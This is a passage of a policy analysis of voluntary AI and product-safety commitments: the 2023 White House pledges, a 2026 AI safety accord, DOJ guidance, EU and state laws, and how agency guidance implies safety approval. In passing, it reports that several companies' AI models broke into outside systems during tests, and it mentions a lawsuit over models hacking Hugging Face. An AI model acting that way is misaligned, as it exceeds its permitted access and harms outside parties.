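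Studies of Responsible Care's results also suggest why the public may overestimate a voluntary programme. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared similar plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But the same researchers found in a separate study that members' plants had fewer accidents. Companies bear much of the cost of an explosion at their own plant, so they may have taken the accident-prevention part of the programme more seriously.

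### US commitments on AI since 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and publishing what the models can and can't do. They were meant to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

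Companies' voluntary safety promises at first led to a binding requirement. An executive order in October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the requirement ended because of an election, not because companies had made promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public disclosures to score all 16 companies that made the commitments, with a detailed rubric for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

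A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the study could credit only what was public, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their security. But a legislator deciding whether the commitments made a law unnecessary would have had the same difficulty knowing whether companies had kept them. In the model's terms, the public couldn't tell whether it was getting 60 or 20.

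By mid-2026 Congress had a bipartisan draft law to consider, the Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the draft and a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published in early June. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI in the same week, with a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable (frontier) models.

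The government did not publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the major companies met officials at the White House in August to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. In a letter of 9 September, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition urged President Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process. A secret programme is a particularly bad substitute for a law because people who might campaign for the law can't compare it with the programme.

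### The September 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both describe the same signers, occasion and four measures, so the names almost certainly refer to one agreement rather than a general accord and a separate set of detailed promises.

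The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

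This is more than the 2023 commitments asked for, and it could provide some safety assurance, but only if the board committee can and will hold back a model after a bad report. The auditor's job is to assess the company's controls, which is different from judging whether a particular model is safe enough for a particular use.

The September text set no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies.) By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. There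 is no deadline for completing an audit, so a company could meet all the others before anyone outside it had examined a model.

The Accord's timing fits well with the model in which soft law displaces legislation. Several signers had recently disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests, and companies have the most reason to volunteer when such incidents make a law more likely. The terms included that companies should police themselves, according to Basu's summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and also aims to prevent "overregulation."

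But the evidence that a law was coming is weak. The president already opposed one, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". These reasons for not legislating would apply even if nobody had signed the Accord. The Accord probably made inaction more comfortable, but nobody has yet identified a bill that had the votes to pass and lost them because of it.

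The signers present the agreement as a beginning. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the text accepts that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this. By contrast, Londono's (2026) *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, in many ways welcomes the agreement as a route to self-regulation. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will offer a better test. If members who had backed a binding audit requirement drop it and cite the Accord as the reason, that would be real evidence of displacement, but if they copy its four layers into a bill, the Accord will have prepared the way for binding requirements.

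### The Justice Department's guidance

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. These are systems for preventing and detecting violations of the law. The department had formed an AI task force a month earlier to coordinate its criminal and civil cases, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

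In its nine-page memo, the Justice Department cites the Accord and expects companies to have rigorous controls that find and fix problems quickly, but says the memo creates no new obligations. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo does not require any particular technology, testing method, records or compliance structure, and that the department says it will not be a "general regulator" of AI.

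The guidance can still influence companies, because prosecutors have discretion over whom to charge. If a company's AI agent helps to commit fraud, prosecutors may ask what the agent was authorised to do, how the company tracked its risks and how managers responded to earlier incidents. They may give the company credit for a serious programme even if it failed to prevent the crime, especially if the company detected the problem early and reported it. Telling the AI to follow the law won't be enough. The guidance therefore gives general counsels a reason to adopt controls like those in the Accord, even at companies that never signed it. Parrillo found that fear of enforcement is one of the pressures that lead companies to comply with guidance.

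The pressure applies only to conduct that might be criminal. Releasing a poorly tested model is not in itself a federal crime, and the memo says that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability. A company's compliance programme could therefore satisfy prosecutors even if the company has little evidence that its model is safe.

The memo could support either theory of soft law. It gives the Accord some legal relevance, which is a small step towards making the Accord binding. But it also lets officials say that existing law already deals with AI misconduct, a familiar argument against a new law. Smalley notes that the memo appeared while the administration faced a backlash, including from some Republican lawmakers, over its hands-off approach.

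### Voluntary codes with a law behind them

The European Union also has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable AI models, but it legislated first. The AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, with further duties for models that pose what it calls systemic risk. The code, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. A company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, must show that it meets the Act by other means. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

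Under that chapter, a company has to write a safety framework, assess each covered model against it and send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time it releases the model. The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, but under the Act, the European Commission can demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

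The code can't displace the duties in the Act, because those already exist. It could still weaken them in practice by defining a broad duty too leniently, and companies helped draft it. This is less dangerous than having no duty at all, and the Commission can ask for more than the code requires.

Some US states give legal protection to companies that follow a voluntary federal framework. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids certain uses of AI, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework for generative AI, or with a similar recognised framework. Colorado included a comparable defence in its 2024 AI law, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect.

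A defence like this gives companies a reason to follow a document they could otherwise ignore, but only because the state also passed a prohibition that companies want protection from. The federal framework describes general practices and sets no threshold for compliance, so courts and officials might accept that a company with good paperwork qualifies even if its safety is poor. Texas reduces that risk a little by also requiring the company to have found the violation itself.

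California went furthest in turning voluntary practice into law. By 2025 several leading AI companies were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed that September, requires large developers to publish such a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers could reasonably assume the requirement was feasible because companies were already doing most of it. This is the clearest AI example of soft law preparing the way for a binding rule. But legislators also stayed close to what companies had accepted. The Act as signed doesn't require an outside audit, so it is less demanding on that point than the unenforceable Accord.

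| Instrument | What a company risks by ignoring it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments of 2023 | Bad publicity | No federal rule has replaced them |
| Accord of September 2026 | Bad publicity, and perhaps less credit from prosecutors | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
| Justice Department guidance | Less credit if prosecutors investigate a crime | Issued on 3 December; the department may add to it |
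| EU code of practice | Having to prove compliance with the AI Act in another way | The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, with enforcement powers due from August 2026 |
| Texas defence | Losing one defence in a lawsuit by the state | In force since January 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | Civil penalties | In force since January 2026 |

Federal preemption could remove the state laws in this table. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, in the AI policy database AGORA, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected the text in July. If Congress passed it and left safety at frontier companies to the Accord, soft law would replace existing binding requirements. Displacement would then be much easier to prove, because nobody would have to guess what the displaced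 rules would have required.

### What happens if companies stop expecting rules

The prospect of a rule can improve safety work before any rule exists. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products, published up to August 2025. Staff who work on fairness, privacy or safety often struggle for money and time, and managers push back when the work might delay a launch. The review identifies four arguments that help these staff: the work takes little effort, it improves profit and reputation, customers want it, and regulation requires it or will in the future.

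The regulatory argument works particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Staff can present a safety review as a condition of doing business in a regulated market rather than as their own ethical preference. Laws that have not yet taken effect can also support this argument, and the review cites the EU's AI Act as an example. Companies have written internal policies, created specialist jobs and set up review procedures in advance of possible scrutiny.

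If soft law convinces companies that no binding rule is coming, staff can no longer use this argument. Likewise, in the model, when the chance that a campaign succeeds falls from 80% to 50%, the voluntary protection that companies need to offer falls from 50 to 20. A voluntary agreement that removes the threat of a law may therefore also remove much of the reason for keeping the agreement, and the damage would come later, when fewer people are watching.

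The evidence doesn't show how large this effect would be. The review cites six studies for its main statement on regulation. Of the 161 studies it covers, 106 relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments. People who do safety work may overrate the arguments they use. Most of the studies also predate generative AI or don't focus on it. The companies that signed the Accord may behave differently from a bank or a software firm.

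The other motives would remain. Many companies that sell AI in the United States also sell it in Europe, so they have to meet the AI Act whatever the US government does. Customers can still demand evidence, and people harmed by AI can sue. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models hacked another company, Hugging Face. A start-up that sells only in the United States faces fewer of these pressures, and the review found that start-ups already struggle most to find resources for such work.

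Companies that expect regulation can also spend money on the wrong things. The review warns of symbolic compliance, where a company satisfies a regulator by creating committees and documents but doesn't change its products. It cites Edelman's research showing that employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building elaborate personnel procedures, which courts came to accept as evidence of good faith even where discrimination continued. An AI company would repeat this pattern under a voluntary agreement if it hired an auditor by 31 December and then ignored the findings.

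Researchers could count job advertisements for AI safety and compliance staff before and after January 2025, when the federal reporting requirement ended, and compare companies that sell in Europe with similar ones that sell only in the United States. If companies fund safety work because they expect rules, hiring should have fallen further at those that sell only in the United States. Job advertisements would miss staff whom companies moved from other teams, and would not show whether the new hires could stop a launch.

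## How official statements come to be read as safety approval

People can mistakenly believe that an agency has judged a product safe, even when every sentence in the agency's guidance is accurate. This belief, called implied approval, can change what they buy.

### A hospital's purchase

Suppose a hospital is considering a program that estimates patients' risk of a heart attack. The hospital thinks 60% of such programs are safe, and it buys one only if it is more than 75% confident that it is safe. The seller says the program is "consistent with FDA guidance". The hospital takes this to mean that the program passed an FDA check, one that 90% of safe programs and 30% of unsafe ones would pass.

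Out of 100 such programs, 54 of the 60 safe ones and 12 of the 40 unsafe ones would pass a real check. A program that passes therefore has an 82% chance of being safe (54 out of 66), and the hospital buys it. But if the FDA only published a document about this type of program, all 100 sellers can use the same phrase, and the chance that a program is safe is still 60%. Hospitals that take the phrase to mean a program passed would accept all 40 unsafe programs instead of 12.

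The hospital might also have a less definite idea of what the FDA did.

| What the hospital believes | Confidence that the program is safe | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA ran the check | 82% | Yes |
| There is an even chance that the FDA ran the check | 71% | No |
| The FDA only turned away the worst sellers, so that 90% of safe programs and 75% of unsafe ones got through | 64% | No |
| The FDA checked nothing | 60% | No |

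A warning therefore prevents the purchase if it leaves the hospital less than about 69% sure that the check took place, even if the hospital isn't completely convinced by it. The misunderstanding changes the decision of only some buyers. A hospital that insists on 90% confidence would want more evidence even after a real check, and one that is content with 55% would buy anyway.

### What people take official status to mean

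Many people overestimate what even genuine approval means. *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), a survey of 2,944 US adults by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, found that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. In fact, the FDA approves many drugs with modest benefits or serious side effects, provided the benefits outweigh the risks.

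Nearly all the cancer patients in the qualitative study *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (2026) knew that the FDA approves new cancer drugs, but few knew that it has several approval pathways. Many understood approval roughly correctly, as a judgement that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Others thought it meant that a drug helps most people or is better than the standard treatment.

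*A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (Krishnamurti et al., 2015) examined the effect of official language more directly. The FDA can designate a drug as a breakthrough therapy when preliminary evidence suggests that it may be a substantial improvement on existing treatments. The designation speeds up development, though the evidence for it may be thin. In the trial, about 600 US adults each read one of five descriptions of an invented lung cancer drug. Every description included the same facts: tumours shrank in about half of the patients, the effect lasted seven months, and side effects included diarrhoea, nausea and vomiting. One version gave only these facts, one added that the drug was "promising", and the other three called it a "breakthrough", two of them with an explanation.

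About 25% of people who saw a drug described as "breakthrough" or "promising" thought it was very effective, compared with 11% of those who read only the facts, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Breakthrough' talk in FDA press releases could unfairly sway consumers*. The share who called the evidence strong rose from 43% to as much as 60%. With roughly 120 people in each group, the difference in perceived effectiveness could plausibly be from 4 to 24 percentage points, so its direction is more certain than its size.

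The result for "promising" complicates the interpretation because this ordinary adjective had about the same effect as the official designation. Readers may simply have responded to praise, or they may have attributed both words to the FDA, since the descriptions imitated its press releases. The experiment can't separate these explanations because readers weren't asked what they thought the FDA had done.

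### When disclaimers work

The two versions with explanations used wording that the FDA requires on some drug labels, to the effect that continued approval may depend on further trials. The explanations made one specific error much less common. Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* reports that 31% of people who read "breakthrough" alone wrongly believed that the drug was proven to save lives, compared with 10% to 16% of those who also read an explanation.

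Schwartz and Woloshin also found that a short explanation could change people's choices. They offered people two heartburn drugs, one newly approved and one that had been on the market for eight years. Of those told nothing more, 34% chose the older drug, compared with 53% of those who read that it takes time to establish the safety of a new drug.

Other caveats have had very little effect. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (2020), Büchter, Betsch and colleagues randomly assigned 1,727 German adults to read one of eight summaries of research on an invented tinnitus drug. The summaries differed in how much uncertainty they expressed and where it came from, but readers' belief in the drug barely varied.

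The best-known official disclaimer is on dietary supplements. Since 1994, US law has let companies claim that a supplement supports some function of the body without FDA approval, as long as the label says, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration", and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease. *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*, a 2015 review of research on this notice by Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues, reached the conclusion in its title. In a 2002 Harris poll, a majority of US adults still thought that a government agency had to approve supplements before sale.

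The wording may be part of the problem. The notice is about the claim on the label, so shoppers can't learn from it whether anyone checked that the pills are safe. They may also take it for a formality if they don't know that a drug company would have to prove the same claim. The explanations that worked included a fact readers could use, such as the possibility that later trials would fail.

By this standard, the usual disclaimer on agency guidance is poor. A lawyer can understand the document's legal force from the heading "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations," but a hospital wouldn't learn from it that the FDA has never seen the product.

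Experiments probably overstate how well disclaimers work, because participants have the text in front of them and know they will be asked questions. Real buyers may never see the warning, or may see it only after the purchase, as with the antibody tests of 2020.

### Upstart's no-action letter

Upstart is a US company whose AI model helps banks decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Besides the usual credit records, the model considers education and employment history, which could disadvantage some racial groups. In September 2017 Upstart received the first no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects lenders' customers. Upstart had told the bureau that some regulatory certainty would help it raise money from investors, according to Banking Exchange's *CFPB grants first no-action letter*.

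In the letter, the CFPB (2017) wrote that its staff had "no present intention" of recommending action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. The agency added in an appendix that the letter was not a determination about the law, a waiver or a safe harbour, that staff did not necessarily agree with Upstart's interpretation of its data, and that they could revoke the letter at any time.

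Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, nevertheless said that the letter "validates" AI underwriting and shows that lenders can do it "within the bounds of fair lending laws". The bureau's staff had declined to decide whether Upstart's model complied with those laws. Future Nexus' *CFPB Announces No-Action Letter to Upstart* (2017) printed Girouard's statement a few lines above the bureau's disclaimer.

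Two years later, Ficklin and Watkins (2019) published some of Upstart's test results on the bureau's blog, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. They reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. They added that Upstart had supplied the results, that the bureau had not replicated them and that the post was not an endorsement. The post still gave Upstart a way to cite a regulator for its own results, and the company announced the same figures with the words "According to the CFPB".

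The bureau renewed the letter in November 2020, this time promising not to bring a discrimination case over the model while the letter was in force. In April 2022 Upstart told the bureau it wanted to add many new variables. The bureau asked for more time to review them, and Upstart, which wanted to move quickly, asked to end the arrangement instead. In the termination order, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the bureau said it had "not performed the analysis necessary" to judge whether the model broke the law. It added that the public might mistake the letter for an endorsement, so it could responsibly keep the letter in force only by monitoring the model more rigorously. That risk had created more work for the bureau, which now had to come closer to doing the review people imagined it had done.

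The letter did not settle whether Upstart's lending was discriminatory. In 2019, the bureau reported on its blog that Upstart's own tests had found no disparities that required further analysis under the company's compliance plan. But after several nonprofit groups raised concerns, Upstart agreed to an independent monitor, who found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals that disadvantaged Black applicants. The monitor and Upstart never agreed on how to assess compliance, and a disparity alone does not prove illegal discrimination.

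It is less clear whether the letter won Upstart much business. In its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), the CFPB noted that Upstart became a market leader after receiving the letter, although other companies had similar models. Bank partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through Upstart in 2021. But Upstart was already growing fast. On the day it received the letter, it reported that monthly lending had more than tripled since the start of 2017.

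### Payactiv's approval order

The CFPB did examine Payactiv's product, but it answered a narrower question than the company's advertising implied. Payactiv lets employees draw earned wages before payday and recovers the money from their next pay packet. On 30 December 2020 the bureau issued an order confirming that the programme, as Payactiv had described it, was not "credit" under the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of loans. The order protected Payactiv from liability under that Act.

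McGuireWoods' *A detailed look at the CFPB's historic approval of Payactiv's earned wage access programme* (2021) lists the features that persuaded the bureau. Payactiv capped each advance at 60% of earned wages, charged at most $1 for a day's access and did not pursue employees for unpaid amounts. These features bear on whether an advance is legally a debt, but they don't establish that workers are better off, since someone who draws wages early every fortnight may keep running short at payday. The bureau blurred this distinction by also crediting the programme with helping people to "bridge the gap between paychecks".

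Payactiv (2020) announced the same day that it was the "First And Only CFPB-Approved" provider. Its chief executive said that the bureau had "validated" the company's work and that employers could "take comfort" in this. The trade press made a similar inference. Bloomberg Law's *PayActiv Gets CFPB Approval for Earned Wage Access Service* (2020) reported that the bureau "gave its blessing" to the products.

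Payactiv (2022) says it changed "CFPB-Approved" to "has an Approval Order from CFPB" after the bureau gave it feedback in early 2021. The new phrase is more accurate, but an employer who doesn't know what the order covered would probably read both the same way.

That October, the National Consumer Law Center (2021) complained to the bureau that Payactiv was calling the order a "clear signal" that the company set the "gold standard", although the order expressly disclaimed any endorsement. The centre wrote that Payactiv was also citing the order to state legislators to support exemptions broad enough to cover products with higher costs than the bureau had considered. The centre was not neutral, since it wanted the law to treat paid wage advances as loans, but the bureau came to share its concern about the advertising.

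On 3 June 2022 the CFPB told Payactiv that it was considering ending the order because of public statements "wrongly suggesting" an endorsement. On 21 June Payactiv asked the bureau to end the order so that it could change its fees without waiting for a review, and the bureau agreed on 30 June. Payactiv did drop its access fees, which makes its stated reason credible, but the threat of termination may also have influenced its request.

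The CFPB's earlier legal conclusion that certain wage advances are not credit may have been sound. Under Russell Vought, the bureau has again given that advice, according to American Banker's *CFPB: Earned wage access is not credit*. But even a correct legal answer can mislead people who think the agency was assessing safety or value.

### Do expert buyers know the difference?

Hospitals and banks may make these mistakes too, even though they have professionals to read official documents. Evidence from doctors suggests that knowing a field doesn't teach people what a regulator's label means. *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards* (Deak, 2016) describes a survey, published in *JAMA*, of a random sample of US internists and specialists, in which 692 of the 1,148 contacted replied. Fierce Pharma's *What does 'breakthrough' mean to docs and consumers?* reports that some 77%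 of physicians thought a breakthrough designation meant "high-quality evidence" that a drug was more effective than current treatments. The FDA requires only preliminary evidence for that designation.

Economists made a comparable mistake about Upstart. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) wrote that the CFPB had analysed Upstart's model and found that its review "did not warrant" any action. They also wrote that the traditional model used for comparison was "developed by the CFPB", which reassured them that it was representative of ordinary lenders. Yet they cited a blog post by Ficklin and Watkins explaining that Upstart had run the comparison and validated the traditional model, and that the bureau had replicated nothing. The bureau may have had some say in the design, but that is much less than developing the model. Carmichael worked at Upstart, so this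 was not a purely outside reading.

Lawyers can also read too much into a document, even when they understand its legal status. Wiley Connect's *CFPB Highlights Innovative Uses of Data and Machine Learning in Credit*, from a law firm, correctly called Upstart's letter a nonbinding green light, but concluded that the results showed alternative data could be used consistently with fair lending laws, although those results came from Upstart. According to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Opinion was misused to claim that fintech payday loans are not "credit"*, a former attorney general of Arizona used the CFPB's 2020 opinion about free wage advances to support a broader conclusion than the bureau had reached.

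Many specialists read these documents correctly. McGuireWoods stressed that Payactiv's order applied only to the facts in its application, and several law firms read the FDA's 2026 software guidance just as carefully. But these firms were advising sellers, and a hospital committee choosing a heart-risk program may not have similar legal advice.

An expert could also defend giving a no-action letter some weight, because the bureau is unlikely to grant one to a company it already suspects, and Upstart had to report its test results regularly. This is similar to the third row of the hospital table, where weak screening raises confidence from 60% to 64%. Treating the letter as a full check would be a bigger mistake than ignoring it entirely.

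Expertise protects buyers best when they use it to test the product, as some laboratories did with antibody kits in 2020. Many expert buyers rely on the seller instead, including most of the financial firms in the Bank of England's survey.

### From drug labels to AI labels

Upstart's product was an AI model, but the experiments on official language described above all concerned drugs or supplements. Applying their results to a label such as "FDA cleared" on diagnostic software is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the agency is the same and the label also records a real decision. Few cleared AI devices have been through trials that measured patients' health, so a buyer who thinks clearance proves that software helps patients would usually be overestimating the evidence.

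The inference is weaker for a phrase such as "follows the NIST framework". Patients may never have heard of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so its name might not reassure them. Corporate buyers are more likely to recognise it and could easily assume that NIST, or at least an auditor, had confirmed the claim, although NIST does not examine products under its framework. Attitudes to AI could also strengthen or weaken the label's effect, since a wary buyer might dismiss any label, while one who can't judge the technology might rely on it more.

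Researchers could find out by showing hospital purchasing staff the same program with the same test results and varying only the official phrase attached to it. They should ask the staff whether they would buy the program and what they think the agency did. Answers to the second question would help show whether staff mistakenly believe the agency checked the program's safety or simply have a good impression of it from the approving words. The "breakthrough" experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

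## How to write guidance that does not imply safety approval

An agency can make its guidance less likely to imply safety approval through the wording it uses, the conditions it attaches and the way it prepares the document. US agencies have official standards for writing guidance, but these mostly concern whether a document is binding.

### What the official standards cover

The FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019) is a regulation that the agency's staff must follow. Every guidance document must include the word "guidance", name the office that issued it, identify whom it applies to and prominently state that it is not binding. Staff can't use words such as "must" unless they are describing an existing legal requirement. For major (Level 1) documents, the agency first publishes a draft and invites comments, unless it decides this is not feasible or appropriate. Level 2 documents, which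 cover existing practice and minor changes, take effect immediately.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set similar standards for most other agencies in its *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007). Under the bulletin, agencies should take comments on a draft and publish a response if the guidance is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The bulletin makes exceptions for emergencies, and nobody can enforce it in court.

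The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2017) warned that an agency can deprive other people of the law's protection by promising in guidance to treat companies less strictly than the law requires. It advised agencies to tell readers how far they can rely on each policy statement. ACUS (2019) extended most of this advice to interpretive rules.

The FDA regulation's rules on public comment were still in force in August 2026. The ACUS recommendations also stand, but agencies are free to ignore them. The OMB bulletin's status is less certain. According to the Department of Transportation's *Background on Guidance*, a 2009 executive order rescinded the order that had accompanied the bulletin, but ACUS still treated the bulletin itself as current in 2017. The bulletin has never covered independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission.

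None of these standards requires an agency to say what safety evidence it examined. OMB's model disclaimer, which closely resembles the FDA's, states that a document creates no rights and that readers can take a different approach.

### Wording

An agency should state plainly what it has and has not examined, because buyers may otherwise assume that a product passed a check. The FDA used two versions of such a statement in its March 2020 policy on COVID-19 tests. Reports from antibody tests were to state that the FDA had not reviewed the test. Reports from diagnostic tests on sale before authorisation were to state that the test "has been validated" and that the FDA's independent review was pending. The first version is better because the second puts the company's own claim of validation next to the FDA's name, and a reader might take "pending" to mean that approval is a formality. However,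 a blunt statement may put buyers off good products.

The agency should also explain why it isn't reviewing the product. It may lack the legal power, have too few staff, or have judged the risk to be low. Only the last reason bears on safety, and only if the agency has evidence for it. The FDA's 2026 guidance on medical software separates programs that Congress exempted from programs the agency has chosen not to regulate. But Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear why the FDA used enforcement discretion for programs that give a single answer, and they worry that risk scores could endanger patients if companies haven't properly validated them. Giving the real reason can be uncomfortable for an agency, especially if the reason is a lack of staff.

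If an agency isn't going to examine the evidence, its guidance should name who will. The FDA did this in its March 2020 policy for tests that states authorised. It wrote that the state took responsibility for testing by its laboratories, and that the FDA would not review the state's process, so a doctor with doubts about such a test knew whom to ask. For antibody tests, the FDA asked developers to validate their products but named nobody to check the results. But if guidance names hospitals as the checkers, a small hospital may take on a duty, and perhaps some legal liability, without the staff to carry it out.

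A company's advertising can undo an agency's careful wording, as Upstart and Payactiv showed. Some binding laws already deal with this. A US share prospectus must state that the Securities and Exchange Commission has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and that telling investors otherwise is a crime. Under FDA regulations, a company misbrands a medical device if it cites its premarket notification in a way that suggests official approval. An agency could achieve a similar effect in guidance by withdrawing its relief from any company that claims an endorsement. It would have to monitor advertising, and it should give companies an accurate sentence to use, because they may otherwise replace one misleading phrase with another.

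Officials need to be equally careful when they speak. OMB's bulletin asks staff to describe the legal effect of guidance accurately in public, and they should be just as accurate about what it means for safety. When the FDA's commissioner announced the January 2026 documents as a cut in "unnecessary regulation", a listener could have concluded that reviewing these products had never protected anyone.

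### Conditions

An agency can attach conditions to its guidance only where it still has a requirement to enforce. For software that Congress has exempted, the FDA can control little except the wording of its guidance.

In its TEMPO pilot, the FDA already gives manufacturers relief from review in return for data on how their devices perform in real use. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, patients must give "enhanced consent" after learning that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data. This is more than most buyers of unreviewed software learn, but some patients may find the words "FDA pilot" reassuring. Adding that the FDA has not authorised the device would make the consent form clearer.

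The simplest condition is that companies notify the agency before they start selling, so that it can trace them later, as the FDA could with antibody tests. A public list of products with the evidence for each would also help buyers. In 2020 the FDA wanted makers of diagnostic tests to post such data online so that buyers could make better decisions about badly designed tests. Buyers could compare products more easily if the agency put the data in one place and one format. But they might mistake an official listing for approval, so the agency should state in every entry that it has not reviewed the product.

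An agency can use incident reports to learn about failures that nobody found before launch, as NHTSA has done with its compulsory crash reports. As with crashes, the agency can't work out an error rate unless companies also report how much people use the product. Reporting takes staff time for both the agency and the companies, and it can make an honest company look worse than one that keeps quiet. The agency should therefore penalise companies for failing to report, not for the number of reports they send.

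#### Numerical thresholds

Numerical criteria make a vague phrase such as "properly validated" testable. The March 2020 policy set them for molecular tests but not for antibody tests. For a molecular test, a laboratory with no known positive samples could prepare at least 30 artificial ones and compare them with at least 30 negative samples. The test had to identify every negative sample correctly.

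That was a reasonable minimum in an emergency, but 30 samples can't reliably separate good products from bad ones. A test that wrongly flags 5% of negative samples would pass by getting all 30 right 21% of the time, while one that wrongly flags only 2% would fail 45% of the time. A larger study is more reliable but costs more, and any fixed number may become outdated as products improve. Companies may also tune their products to pass the study.

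#### Expiry dates and triggers

The March 2020 policy on antibody tests had no end date. ACUS recommends that agencies announce how long a waiver or exemption will last, even if it is indefinite. A fixed term forces an agency to review the evidence again. It also shortens the period in which a company can count on revenue. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) warns companies that relief under TEMPO may be temporary, because the FDA will probably want participants to obtain authorisation eventually.

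If guidance expires in three years, a company has little reason to delay a launch now. As the expiry date approaches, the company may hold back new products because it will soon learn whether a strict rule is coming. The agency can shorten that pause by announcing a year early whether it will renew the guidance.

A trigger brings review back sooner if something goes wrong. In 2020 the FDA recommended that laboratories confirm their first five positive and first five negative results with an authorised test. If any result didn't match, the laboratory was to tell the FDA and take steps such as halting tests and correcting its report. This trigger did not depend on an official noticing a pattern first. A trigger that depends on a company's own incident reports is weaker because it gives the company a reason not to file them. Independent retesting avoids that problem, but somebody has to pay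 for it.

### Process

Public comment gives patients and buyers a chance to object before an exemption takes effect. The FDA cited the COVID-19 emergency when it skipped this step in March 2020. The law firm Arnold & Porter found no sign that the agency had made a similar determination for the January 2026 documents, although the changes looked large enough for Level 1, the category of guidance that normally requires public comment first. The firm thinks opponents might be able to challenge the documents in court on that ground.

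Companies value the chance to comment too. When the FDA considered issuing more major guidance without prior comment, several industry groups objected, according to RAPS's *Industry advises FDA not to issue more guidances*. But a comment period doesn't guarantee that the final guidance will stay close to the draft. Epstein Becker Green's *Stranger Things* says the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA in 2023 to rescind its 2022 software guidance, arguing that it departed materially from the draft. The FDA's regulation allows a second draft in such cases, though this would add delay.

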